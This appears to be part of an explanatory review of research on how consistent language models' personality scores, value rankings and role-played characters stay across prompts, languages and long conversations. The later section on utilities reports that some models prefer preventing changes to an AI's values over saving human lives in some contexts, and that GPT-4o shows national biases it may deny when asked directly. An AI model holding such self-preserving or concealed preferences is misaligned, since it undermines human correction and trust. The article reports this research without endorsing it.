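Shuffling the statements changed the models' answers, even though the software always picked the most likely reply. The models answered one statement at a time with their earlier answers still in the context, so a new order changed what came before each statement. In an August 2025 version of their paper, Tosato and colleagues reported an average shift of 20% of the scale. The abstract of the conference version says only that the shifts can be large.

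**Paraphrase.** The researchers also used 100 rewordings of each statement. In the four models with more than 50 billion weights, rewording made answers significantly more variable than shuffling alone, but only by about 0.2 points or less on the five-point scale. The 19 smaller models showed no significant difference, although the August 2025 version had reported one (*p* < 0.001).

Larger models gave more consistent answers. They also described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, often beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that this could explain some of the consistency, because a model that already gives the top rating has little room to vary.

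**Reasoning.** Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Doing so made their answers more variable, including those of the two Claude models. The reasoning texts suggest that this happens because a model may justify agreement in one run and disagreement in the next, then answer accordingly. The software picked words partly at random in this experiment, with and without reasoning, and a longer text gives that randomness more opportunities to change the answer.

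Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made small models much less consistent and the four large ones more consistent. Large models may be better at using their previous answers as a guide. However, the earlier questions all came from the same questionnaire, so this result is weak evidence of how an unrelated conversation, such as one about chess, would affect a model's answers.

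The instability doesn't seem to come from asking a computer program about human life. The researchers replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects" and made similar changes to other statements, but the answers varied about as much as before.

The form of a questionnaire may affect a model's scores more than its content does. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, changing one part of the prompt at a time. In most of them, rewording the instructions or changing the symbols that label the answers shifted the results more than rewording the statement or the persona description. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a measure taken from a model's internal calculations varied much less than its questionnaire answers when the wording changed.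 Part of an apparent change in personality may therefore arise only when the model turns those calculations into a letter or a number.

### What does a standard deviation of 0.3 mean?

According to Tosato and colleagues, even models with more than 400 billion weights have standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Answers on this scale are whole numbers, so a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If it answers 5 in one run out of five, the standard deviation is 0.4.

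The researchers warn that rare answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden changes of behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.3, three standard deviations is 0.9 points, less than one step on the scale. But 0.3 is an average over many statements, so the answers to a few of them may vary much more.

In the Big Five questionnaire, a trait score averages the answers to about nine statements, which evens out some of the variation. If the answers varied independently, the standard deviation of the trait score would be 0.3/√9, or 0.1. If they rose and fell together, it would stay at 0.3. If people's scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is plausible for this questionnaire, the model's variation would be between one-seventh and about two-fifths of the spread between people.

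People also vary when they answer twice. If *r* is the correlation between two sittings and nothing has really changed in between, the standard deviation of one person's answers around their own average is

spread between people × √(1 − *r*)

This comes to 0.35 with a spread of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.75, the six-week figure for values in the human benchmarks. By this estimate, the largest models in PERSIST vary no more than a person who fills in a questionnaire again six weeks later. The comparison is rough because the human figure is for values, while the PERSIST figures are for traits. PERSIST's own human data can't be used to check it, because they show how people differ from one another, not how much one person varies. Some of the small models varied much more, with average standard deviations of several times 0.3.

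### Newer models

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires on personality and morality to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered five times in English and five times in Chinese. Results were very similar across runs in the same language, especially for the two GPT models. Switching languages changed the average scores more. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty and respect for authority, and lower on fairness and agreeableness.

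Some of this shift may come from missing answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 45% of the items in English and 31% in Chinese, so its averages in the two languages are based partly on different questions.

Values may depend less on language. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports correlations of 0.954 to 0.991 between the value profiles models gave in different languages. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, had one of the two highest correlations, although it was among the models that moved furthest in Shao and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questionnaires, and a correlation can stay high while the scores move, as long as their pattern relative to each other stays similar.

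In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread between people. They put 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios to each of 106 models, and compared the results with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people in the most uniform national group. A version of GPT-3.5 varied little, scoring 0.099 on the paper's measure of spread, compared with 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-3.5's shifts can therefore be very large relative to the effect of shuffling the answers but small relative to the differences within a country. This doesn't show that models are steadier than individual people, because one adult answering the same questions repeatedly would also vary less than a whole nation.

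In recent tests, models' scores shift most when a prompt directly asks them to take account of a situation. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used situations such as a divorce or the loss of a job. After the divorce prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism score rose by more than 14 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and its agreeableness fell by more than 12. Without such a prompt, its scores barely changed over five trials. These shifts are weak evidence of instability, because a model that describes itself as distressed after being told to consider a divorce is following instructions.

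The human figures in that study don't help much either. Yu and colleagues report that models often react ten times as strongly as people, but their table gives Claude a coefficient of 0.071 for divorce, which is close to the human 0.051. Claude's coefficient is also impossible to reconcile with a fall of 12 points. Yu and colleagues themselves call the human comparison qualitative.

Models also differ in how far a request can move their scores. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares value scores under a neutral prompt with scores under prompts for and against each value. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 both score high on benevolence (1.88 and 1.99) and low on power (−1.95 and −1.41). With a prompt in favour of power, GPT-5.6's power score rises only to −0.42, while Gemini 3's rises to 2.42, higher than its benevolence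 score under any of the three prompts. Averaged over the ten values, the gap between scores under the prompts for and against a value is 1.3 points for GPT-5.6, 2.0 for Claude 4.5 and 3.6 for Gemini 3.

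## Do characters played by a model keep their order across conversations?

The large shifts in average scores may not have changed the order of a model's characters, since all the characters could have shifted together. In the 2024 study, Kovač and colleagues found that models kept this order poorly. The best of the 21 models reached a rank-order correlation of 0.43 when playing fictional characters and 0.50 when playing real people, compared with 0.66 for the young Italians between the ages of 20 and 28. On the group's later leaderboard, the best models reach about 0.81.

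### Gandalf checks a sentence

In this study, each character has a short conversation on each of five topics with a second copy of the model playing a human user, and then answers the PVQ-40. The simulated user asks Gandalf for a joke, opens a chess game, invites him to write a poem together, asks about the battle of Hastings, and asks him to correct a garbled sentence about a nosebleed.

The researchers chose the Tolkien characters by the length of their Wikipedia pages, then swapped some for women and villains to balance the group. The 50 real people come from an online list of famous figures and range from Mother Teresa to Joseph Stalin. The members of each group probably differ more from one another in their values than 270 young Italians do, which should make their order easier to keep.

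The 21 models belong to six families: Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5. Some are base models, trained only to continue text. Others have also been fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The table gives the results for the most stable models, with the approximate chance that two characters keep their order from one topic to another.

| Who | Rank-order correlation | Chance that a pair keeps its order |
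| --- | --- | --- |
| Italians, from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 73% |
| Pupils, from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 69% |
| Mixtral (instruction-tuned), real people | 0.50 | 67% |
| Qwen 72B, real people | 0.46 | 65% |
| Mixtral (instruction-tuned), Tolkien characters | 0.43 | 64% |
| The same Mixtral with rounded weights, Tolkien characters | 0.30 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned, version 0.2), Tolkien characters | 0.28 | 59% |
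| Qwen 72B, Tolkien characters | 0.24 | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, late 2023, Tolkien characters | 0.20 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024, Tolkien characters | 0.15 | 55% |

Every model fell below both human figures, but only the Italian figure came from adults. The Llama 2 and Phi models did worse than the other families with both groups of characters. Moving the persona instruction to a different part of the prompt did not improve Llama 2's results.

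Rounding each of Mixtral's weights from 16 bits to 4, which saves memory, lowered the correlation for the Tolkien characters from 0.43 to 0.30, so their order seems to depend partly on small details of the weights. The newer version of GPT-3.5 was slightly less stable than the older one in all the experiments. Kovač and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it further to avoid unwanted behaviour, which would make it worse at playing villains. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish what it had changed.

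Mixtral probably distinguished between the characters rather than ordering them mostly by chance, despite the correlation of 0.43. The researchers had GPT-4 sort the characters into good, bad and complex, then placed each character on a map according to its value scores in all the conversations. Heroes such as Gandalf ended up on one side and villains such as Sauron on the other, with the complex characters in between. The instability therefore probably concerns finer distinctions, such as whether Legolas or Gimli cares more about security.

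The choice of topics affects the result too. With 14 topics instead of five, the average correlation was 0.33 for Mixtral and 0.22 for Mistral 7B. Correlations were lowest between conversations that began with long messages, whereas most of the five original openings were a sentence or two.

### Drift towards the neutral profile

Kovač and colleagues then tested longer conversations. They used only Mixtral, the most stable model, with the Tolkien characters and a single run. The rank-order correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.17 after 35 and about 0.16 after 43. At a correlation of 0.16, two characters have a 55% chance of keeping their order, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

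However, each character's own ranking of the ten values stayed as consistent between topics as before. If Gollum's and Galadriel's rankings each hardly depend on the topic, but the characters' order relative to each other keeps changing, the two rankings have probably become similar.

To check this, the researchers estimated Mixtral's neutral profile, which is how it ranks the values without a persona or an earlier conversation. They averaged each value's rank over 50 shuffles of the answer options. The longer the conversations, the more closely the characters' rankings matched this neutral profile. Mixtral seems to have played the characters less and less.

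The characters don't have to become identical for their order to break down. Suppose that the lasting differences between characters on one value have a standard deviation of *S*, and that the topic and chance add further variation with a standard deviation of *N* in each conversation. The correlation between two conversations is then

*r* = *S*² / (*S*² + *N*²)

*S* is 0.85 times *N* when *r* is 0.42, and 0.44 times *N* when *r* is 0.16. So if *N* stays the same, the correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.16 when the differences between the characters (*S*) shrink by about half.

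The formula also gives a simpler explanation for another of the study's results. The researchers compared the characters' order before any conversation with their order after each topic. As the conversations got longer, the orders moved away from the starting order and even further from one another. Kovač and colleagues conclude that different topics pull the characters in different directions. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the characters grew more alike while chance variation stayed the same. The starting order would still reflect the full differences between the characters, so it would correlate better with each later order than the later orders would with one another.

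The researchers suspect that the drift comes from fine-tuning, which mostly trains models to be helpful assistants. A single run with one model is not enough to test that idea or to show that other models drift the same way.

### Newer models reach 0.81

The Flowers Team's leaderboard gives rank-order correlations for 31 models, including two from the 2024 study. Fourteen score above 0.66.

| Model | Rank-order correlation |
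| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (long-context version) | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 |
| Mixtral (also in the 2024 study) | 0.28 |
| phi-4 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B (also in the 2024 study) | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 |
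| Dummy entry | −0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.81, two characters keep their order about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the Italians. However, the Italians had eight years to change, while the characters had only a conversation.

The Flowers Team changed the test in several ways, most of which probably made it harder:

- **Topics.** In 2024, all the characters had the same topic at the same time. In most of the leaderboard's conversations, each character has a different one. If chess raises achievement scores and poetry lowers them, the character who played chess can now overtake the one who wrote a poem. When everyone played chess, the same shift left the order intact.
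- **Length.** Many conversations start from Reddit posts, and the contexts can be up to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.
- **Partners.** The chess and grammar conversations still have the same opening for everyone, but the second copy of the model now plays another character from the group instead of a human user.
- **Characters.** There is a new group of 50, balanced by gender.
- **Repetition.** Each test uses one random order of the answer options instead of five, because the 2024 results had varied little between orders.
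- **No conversation.** The models also answer the questionnaire without any conversation beforehand. This is presumably easier, so it could raise a model's average if the leaderboard includes it.

The team also added a second values questionnaire, used only without a conversation, and statistical checks on whether the answers fit Schwartz's theory.

The two models that took both tests scored lower on the leaderboard. Mixtral fell from 0.43 with the Tolkien characters to 0.28, and Mistral 7B fell from 0.28 to 0.03, close to the score of the dummy entry, which is presumably a program that answers at random. The newer models' high scores are therefore unlikely to come from an easier test. Results from two old models aren't enough to rule this out, since long Reddit posts may confuse them more than they confuse newer models. But the leaderboard test would then have to be harder for the old models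 and easier for the new ones.

Newer models are not always more stable. Llama 4 Scout scores well below Llama 3.1 70B, and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large scores 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the July version. Size seems to matter a great deal among the Llama 3 models, whose scores range from 0.02 with one billion weights to 0.81 with 70 billion. Yet Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scores slightly higher than Qwen3 with 235 billion, and phi-4 scores only 0.10 although it is about as large as the Qwen2.5 model that scores 0.66. Training must account for much of the difference. In 2024, Kovač and colleagues suspected that the amount and quality of training data mattered more than model size.

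The leaderboard has no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none newer than the Qwen3 and Llama 4 generation of spring 2025. It therefore leaves out the models behind the most widely used chatbots.

### A hundred rounds later

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations much longer than 6,000 tokens. The models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of questions and answers. Some conversations used questions about the character, such as their favourite book, while others used ordinary requests from real chatbot users, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

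The characters became less distinct in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted practical help. By the end, 41% fewer patterns of words distinguished replies in character from ordinary ones. When asked what kind of drug crack is, the model playing Lestat described itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant. In interviews about the Big Five traits, the models' answers moved away from the character's known personality and towards the answers they gave without a character. Kovač and colleagues found the same drift in Mixtral, an older model, when they measured values instead of traits.

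Characters faded less in larger models, but they faded even in the largest. The instructions were still in context, because even the longest conversations were shorter than the maximum each model can handle. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the few lines that describe the character.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found much less drift in questionnaire answers. They had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms through conversations of 18 turns. At three points, each model filled in an ADHD questionnaire in character, and three other models rated the symptoms that showed in the conversation. The self-reports changed by 0.2 points or less on a 36-point scale, but the other models' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom characters and 2.4 for the moderate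 ones. Among the high-symptom characters, the largest fall was 5.5 points, for GPT-5.1, and the smallest reported was 1.6, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Although the PVQ-40 is also a self-report, these results are only limited evidence that newer models would keep their characters' order on values through a long conversation, because the test was easy. The assigned symptom level accounted for 91% of the variation in self-reports, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.91 in the formula above, largely because the levels were so far apart. In separate conversations, the average self-reports were about 1 for low, 19 for moderate and 29 for high. Keeping those three levels in order is easier than keeping 60 characters in order on benevolence. The instructions also described the same symptoms that the questionnaire measured, whereas a model playing Gandalf isn't told how much he cares about security.

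The conversations were also much shorter than those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Nobody has repeated the 43-message test of value rankings with one of the models that score 0.81, so their characters might be more stable than Mixtral's were.

### Fading or fewer chances to show?

Outside ratings may fall because the model has stopped keeping to the character, or because the conversation has moved on to subjects where the character's traits don't come up. A student shows more signs of ADHD when describing a chaotic maths lesson than when discussing what to have for dinner, even if the student hasn't changed.

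*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with five models, provides evidence for the second explanation. In free conversations about the school day, the ratings of high-symptom students fell by 4.0 points over nine turns. When the researchers replaced the conversation partner with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1, although the models still wrote their own replies. The regular questions may have helped the models stay in character, or may just have brought up the symptoms again each time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from this experiment.

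Stories may help characters last in the same way, by repeatedly giving them something to react to. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters through complete replays of simulated stories and scored their knowledge, relationships and traits against the character descriptions. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical score neither rose nor fell over the story. When the models had no description and had to infer the character from the story so far, they matched the original less closely as the text grew.

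This is the best evidence against inevitable drift, but it may apply only to characters that the models played well. The researchers excluded between 17% and 34% of the characters, depending on the model, because they failed a check on whether the persona was present. A score for staying in character also doesn't measure choices. The model with the description and the model without it disagreed on about one decision in four. The persona determined the action in 54% to 68% of those cases for five of the models, but in only 36% for Gemini.

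*Knowing But Not Doing*, which tested ten models with the PVQ-40, similarly found that models did worse when they had to hold a particular value as a persona than when they only had to identify it.

Models can also drift away from their usual assistant role when they have no other character to play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found such drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy but little in conversations about coding. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, however, found it in 17 of 23 models after a long coding session. A long conversation therefore weakens the effect of the starting role, but the model moves closer to its neutral profile only if the conversation doesn't suggest some other behaviour.

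### Do reminders help?

If a long conversation dilutes the instructions, repeating them should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models. The models again played students with ADHD, this time telling a friend about the school day over 28 messages. Four models rated the symptoms every four messages on a scale from 0 to 54.

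Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the researchers inserted either a two-sentence reminder to stay in character or the full description of the student. They did this at fixed points or only when the ratings had moved far enough from the first ones. In a further condition, another model compared the latest ratings with the first, symptom by symptom, and wrote a short instruction to correct the difference.

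| Help | First rating | Last rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Short reminder after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Full description at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Full description after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Tailored instruction after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without intervention, the students lost nearly three-quarters of their visible symptoms, even with models released in 2026. Repeating the full description worked better than the short reminder, but the symptoms still fell by half. Intervening only after the model had drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a schedule.

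Leins and colleagues report that tailored instructions slowed the decline by 87%, but that figure leaves out the early part of the conversation, before any help could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the ratings fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, a 61% smaller decline. The test also favored the tailored instructions, because the model that wrote them was given the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score. The instructions may have helped the student display those symptoms without making the rest of the character more convincing.

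### Training models to stay in character

Developers can also change the model's weights. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common failure to stay in character. For example, a model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few encouraging words from the therapist. Training models to be helpful and upbeat probably contributes to this, since it rewards the opposite of what the role requires.

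In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training adjusts the weights so that highly rated replies become more likely. Here a second model checked each line of the conversation against the character's description, and the score was

consistency = lines that fit the description / all lines

The second model's ratings matched those of human raters in 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for three roles. Consistency rose by 58.5% for a partner in casual conversation, 20.6% for a student and 37.6% for a patient. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model's scores for these roles are 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66. If the gains are relative to those scores, the trained models reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The scores stayed high in longer conversations. People who read a small number of the new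 dialogues also found them more consistent. Their judgment matters because the researchers used the same score for training and testing, so a model could have learned to score higher without playing the character better.

Other methods train a model on examples. In *PersonaArena* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 1,228 examples of role-play improved its average score by 22% on characters that were not in the training data. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, measured how easily a classifier could recognise each speaker early and late in the discussion. Fine-tuning reduced the average change between the two from 0.128 to 0.080, although it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons. Some of the remaining change came from speakers becoming easier to recognise as the meeting went on.

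*Open Character Training* (2025) builds a character into the weights instead of describing it in the prompt. The researchers inserted a reply in the ordinary assistant style, asked the model to continue, and used a classifier to check whether it returned to its character. Models that had only learned to imitate replies in character scored between 0.66 and 0.84. Further training on texts in which the model reflects on its own character raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.95. This approach suits a company that wants its assistant to have one steady personality, but it is less useful for simulating a population, because 50 characters might need 50 sets of weights.

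Commercial developers now train models for role-play too. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes role-play as a separate part of the models' training, with its own data, benchmark and reward. The benchmark penalises breaks in character and logical errors over long conversations, and the training also uses feedback from the company's users. According to an overview in *CustomerSim* (2026), most reinforcement learning for personas still concerns fictional characters in games and role-play.

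It is unclear how much these methods would raise rank-order stability, because they mostly compare each character with its own description. A model could play Gandalf and Elrond convincingly in every conversation but change which of them cares more about tradition. A reward based on the order of a whole group of characters would train for this stability more directly.

Perfect consistency might also be the wrong goal for simulating people. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that people change their minds during a conversation, and that their own training method may penalise a character that does so for good reason. A simulated group whose rank-order correlation stayed at 1 for eight years would be much less like the young Italians than one whose correlation fell to 0.66.

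## Does a model that plays no character keep its ranking of values?

A model that plays no character can rank the ten values quite consistently. In the 2024 study, Kovač and colleagues also gave the PVQ-40 to models without a persona and compared each model's ranking after one conversation topic with its ranking after another. The most consistent model, Mixtral, had an average ipsative correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.59 for people between the ages of 20 and 28.

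| Who | Ipsative correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Mixtral (instruction-tuned) | 0.84 |
| The same Mixtral with rounded weights | 0.82 |
| Swedish soldiers, over six months | 0.75 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.73 |
| Pupils, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr | 0.62 |
| Dutch adults, over twelve years | 0.61 |
| Italians, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned, version 0.2) | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B (tuned for chat) | 0.47 |
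| Phi-2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.17 |

Ten values make 45 pairs. The earlier formula for how often two people keep their order implies that about 8 of these pairs change order between two topics when the correlation is 0.84, and about 13 when it is 0.59.

Kovač and colleagues don't conclude that Mixtral's values are steadier than an adult's. The comparison favours the models, so a model can score above the human figure without having steadier values. A quarter of the Dutch panel also matched Mixtral over a far longer period, with coefficients above 0.84 over twelve years.

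Every fine-tuned model was more stable than its base version, but fine-tuning did not consistently stabilize the order of characters. Longer conversations did not change the ipsative correlation, with or without a persona.

### Why the ranking survives when the characters' order doesn't

Like Anna, Bruno, Carla and Dario, Mixtral's characters can all keep valuing benevolence far more than power, even if the order of who values benevolence most changes. This can happen because the gaps between characters on benevolence are smaller than the gap between benevolence and power.

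The formula from the previous section, *r* = *S*² / (*S*² + *N*²), gives a rough estimate of the spread that each correlation requires. *N* is the variation that each conversation adds. For a model's own ranking, *S* is the spread between the ten values, and a correlation of 0.84 requires it to be 2.3 times *N*. For the characters' order, *S* is the spread between characters on one value, and a correlation of 0.43 requires it to be 0.87 times *N*. If *N* is the same in both cases, the ten values only have to be about 2.6 times as far apart as the characters. That is easy to believe of chat models, which usually put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

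A high ipsative correlation therefore mainly shows that values which were far apart stay far apart. It is weak evidence that values with similar scores, such as security and achievement, keep their order.

### The case for coherent preferences

Asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes gives a more detailed ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, with the two outcomes in both orders.

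They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Because answers vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal averages give 50%. If the averages differ by as much as the square root in the formula, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

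If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak, no set of utilities can fit its preferences. A quarter of all triples of options would form such a cycle if a model chose at random, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models. Utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the researchers could estimate the utilities from the larger models' internal calculations. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum.

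Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't merely repeat opinions from their training data. Some of these models' preferences are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this when asked directly.

The researchers also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depend on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the instructions and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the questions after long software engineering tasks, which have little to do with values. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. In GPT-4o-mini, the utilities of seven sampled outcomes barely changed as the researchers added more of the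 software text.

This is good evidence that choices follow a consistent order within one kind of prompt, but weaker evidence that the order stays the same in every context. A model could avoid cycles entirely both in a school essay and in a Reddit post, yet rank the outcomes differently in each.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly as a reward for better work, and concluded that coherent preferences are not evidence of motivation in other contexts. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from decisions under uncertainty predict later actions much better than stated preferences do.

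### The same choice in a Reddit post

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's preferences change with the task it is performing. They gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. They named the task in a line before the question and, in a line after it, told the model to reason within that task. The models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing, but the main patterns also held when they had to answer immediately.

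In one experiment, the models chose which of two countries has better "vibes", is more democratic or ranks higher on one of four other traits. The other repeated the design of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. Each model made 126,000 choices about countries and 122,500 about outcomes, so the five models made more than 1.2 million in total.

In the country experiment, changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording the question. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the ranking in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while rewording did so in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about as many as one would expect by chance. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual in video scripts, and countries of the Global North higher than usual when answering the bare question.

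The rankings of the 50 outcomes look very stable at first. Their average correlation between contexts was 0.96. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. (Each outcome had ten chances to do so, one for each pair of contexts. In any single comparison, 21.9% changed significantly.)

An invented example with ten outcomes shows how both can be true:

| Outcome | Rank in a news article | Rank in a Reddit post |
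| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving a life in region A | 1 | 3 |
| Saving a life in region B | 2 | 2 |
| Saving a life in region C | 3 | 1 |
| Saving 100 elephants | 4 | 4 |
| Saving 100 dogs | 5 | 5 |
| Receiving $10,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Receiving $100 | 7 | 7 |
| Owing $100 | 8 | 8 |
| Owing $10,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Nuclear war | 10 | 10 |

The order of the three regions has reversed, so the correlation among them is −1, but across all ten outcomes it is 0.95 because lives still rank above money and money above nuclear war. With 50 outcomes, the correlation can stay high despite even more changes. If every outcome swapped places with a neighbour, all 50 would have a new rank, but the correlation would be 0.998.

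The real rankings changed most within particular subjects. The correlations in the table below are averages over the five models, and the "least similar contexts" are the two in which a model's rankings agreed least.

| Subject | Average correlation | Correlation between the least similar contexts | Average move (places out of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
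| The model's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Power and resources for AI | 0.96 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.4 |

The human-life outcomes are preventing a death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions. Qwen's rankings of them correlated at only 0.42 between its two least similar contexts. Qwen may have strong preferences between regions that reverse with the task, but if its utilities for these outcomes are close together, small shifts would be enough to reorder them. Most people would presumably want a model to value lives in different regions about equally.

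### How many lives for a million dollars?

Distances between utilities can change even when the order doesn't. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero, then divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. When they compared human lives with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio changed by a factor of about 1.9.

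Comparing the two most extreme of the five contexts gives a larger difference than comparing two chosen at random. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why a tenth of the pairs changed by a factor of 22 or more.

Trhlik and colleagues' ratios aren't quite the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for how utility grows with quantity,

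*U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

and calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of another. Because the curve flattens, a small shift in utility can correspond to a large change in the number of units. With *a* = 0.5, for example, raising *b* by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying the number of lives by 2.7. The rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life may therefore be even more sensitive to context than the ratios in the later study.

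### Which model moves most?

By most of the study's measures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models.

| Model | Comparisons with a significant change of rank | Outcomes that changed significantly at least once | Average move (places) | Change in the median utility ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
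| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |

However, Claude's outcomes moved less on average than those of three of the other models. Claude probably answers more consistently within each context, so smaller differences between contexts become statistically significant. The same pattern is clearer in the two Llama models. The larger one had more significant changes than the smaller one, but its outcomes moved only about half as far.

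Some of Claude's rankings still changed sharply between contexts. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the bare question would not have detected this.

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, report that the value rankings of large models are much easier to influence than those of small ones. They tested eight models with six methods, including direct instructions, persuasion, personas and scenarios, and found scenarios the most effective. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent, because a more capable model is likely both to answer the same request consistently and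 to adapt more fully when the request changes. But size isn't the only factor. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how often 30 models preferred long-term options under eight framings. The share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly changed in others.

### Whose preferences appear in a Reddit post?

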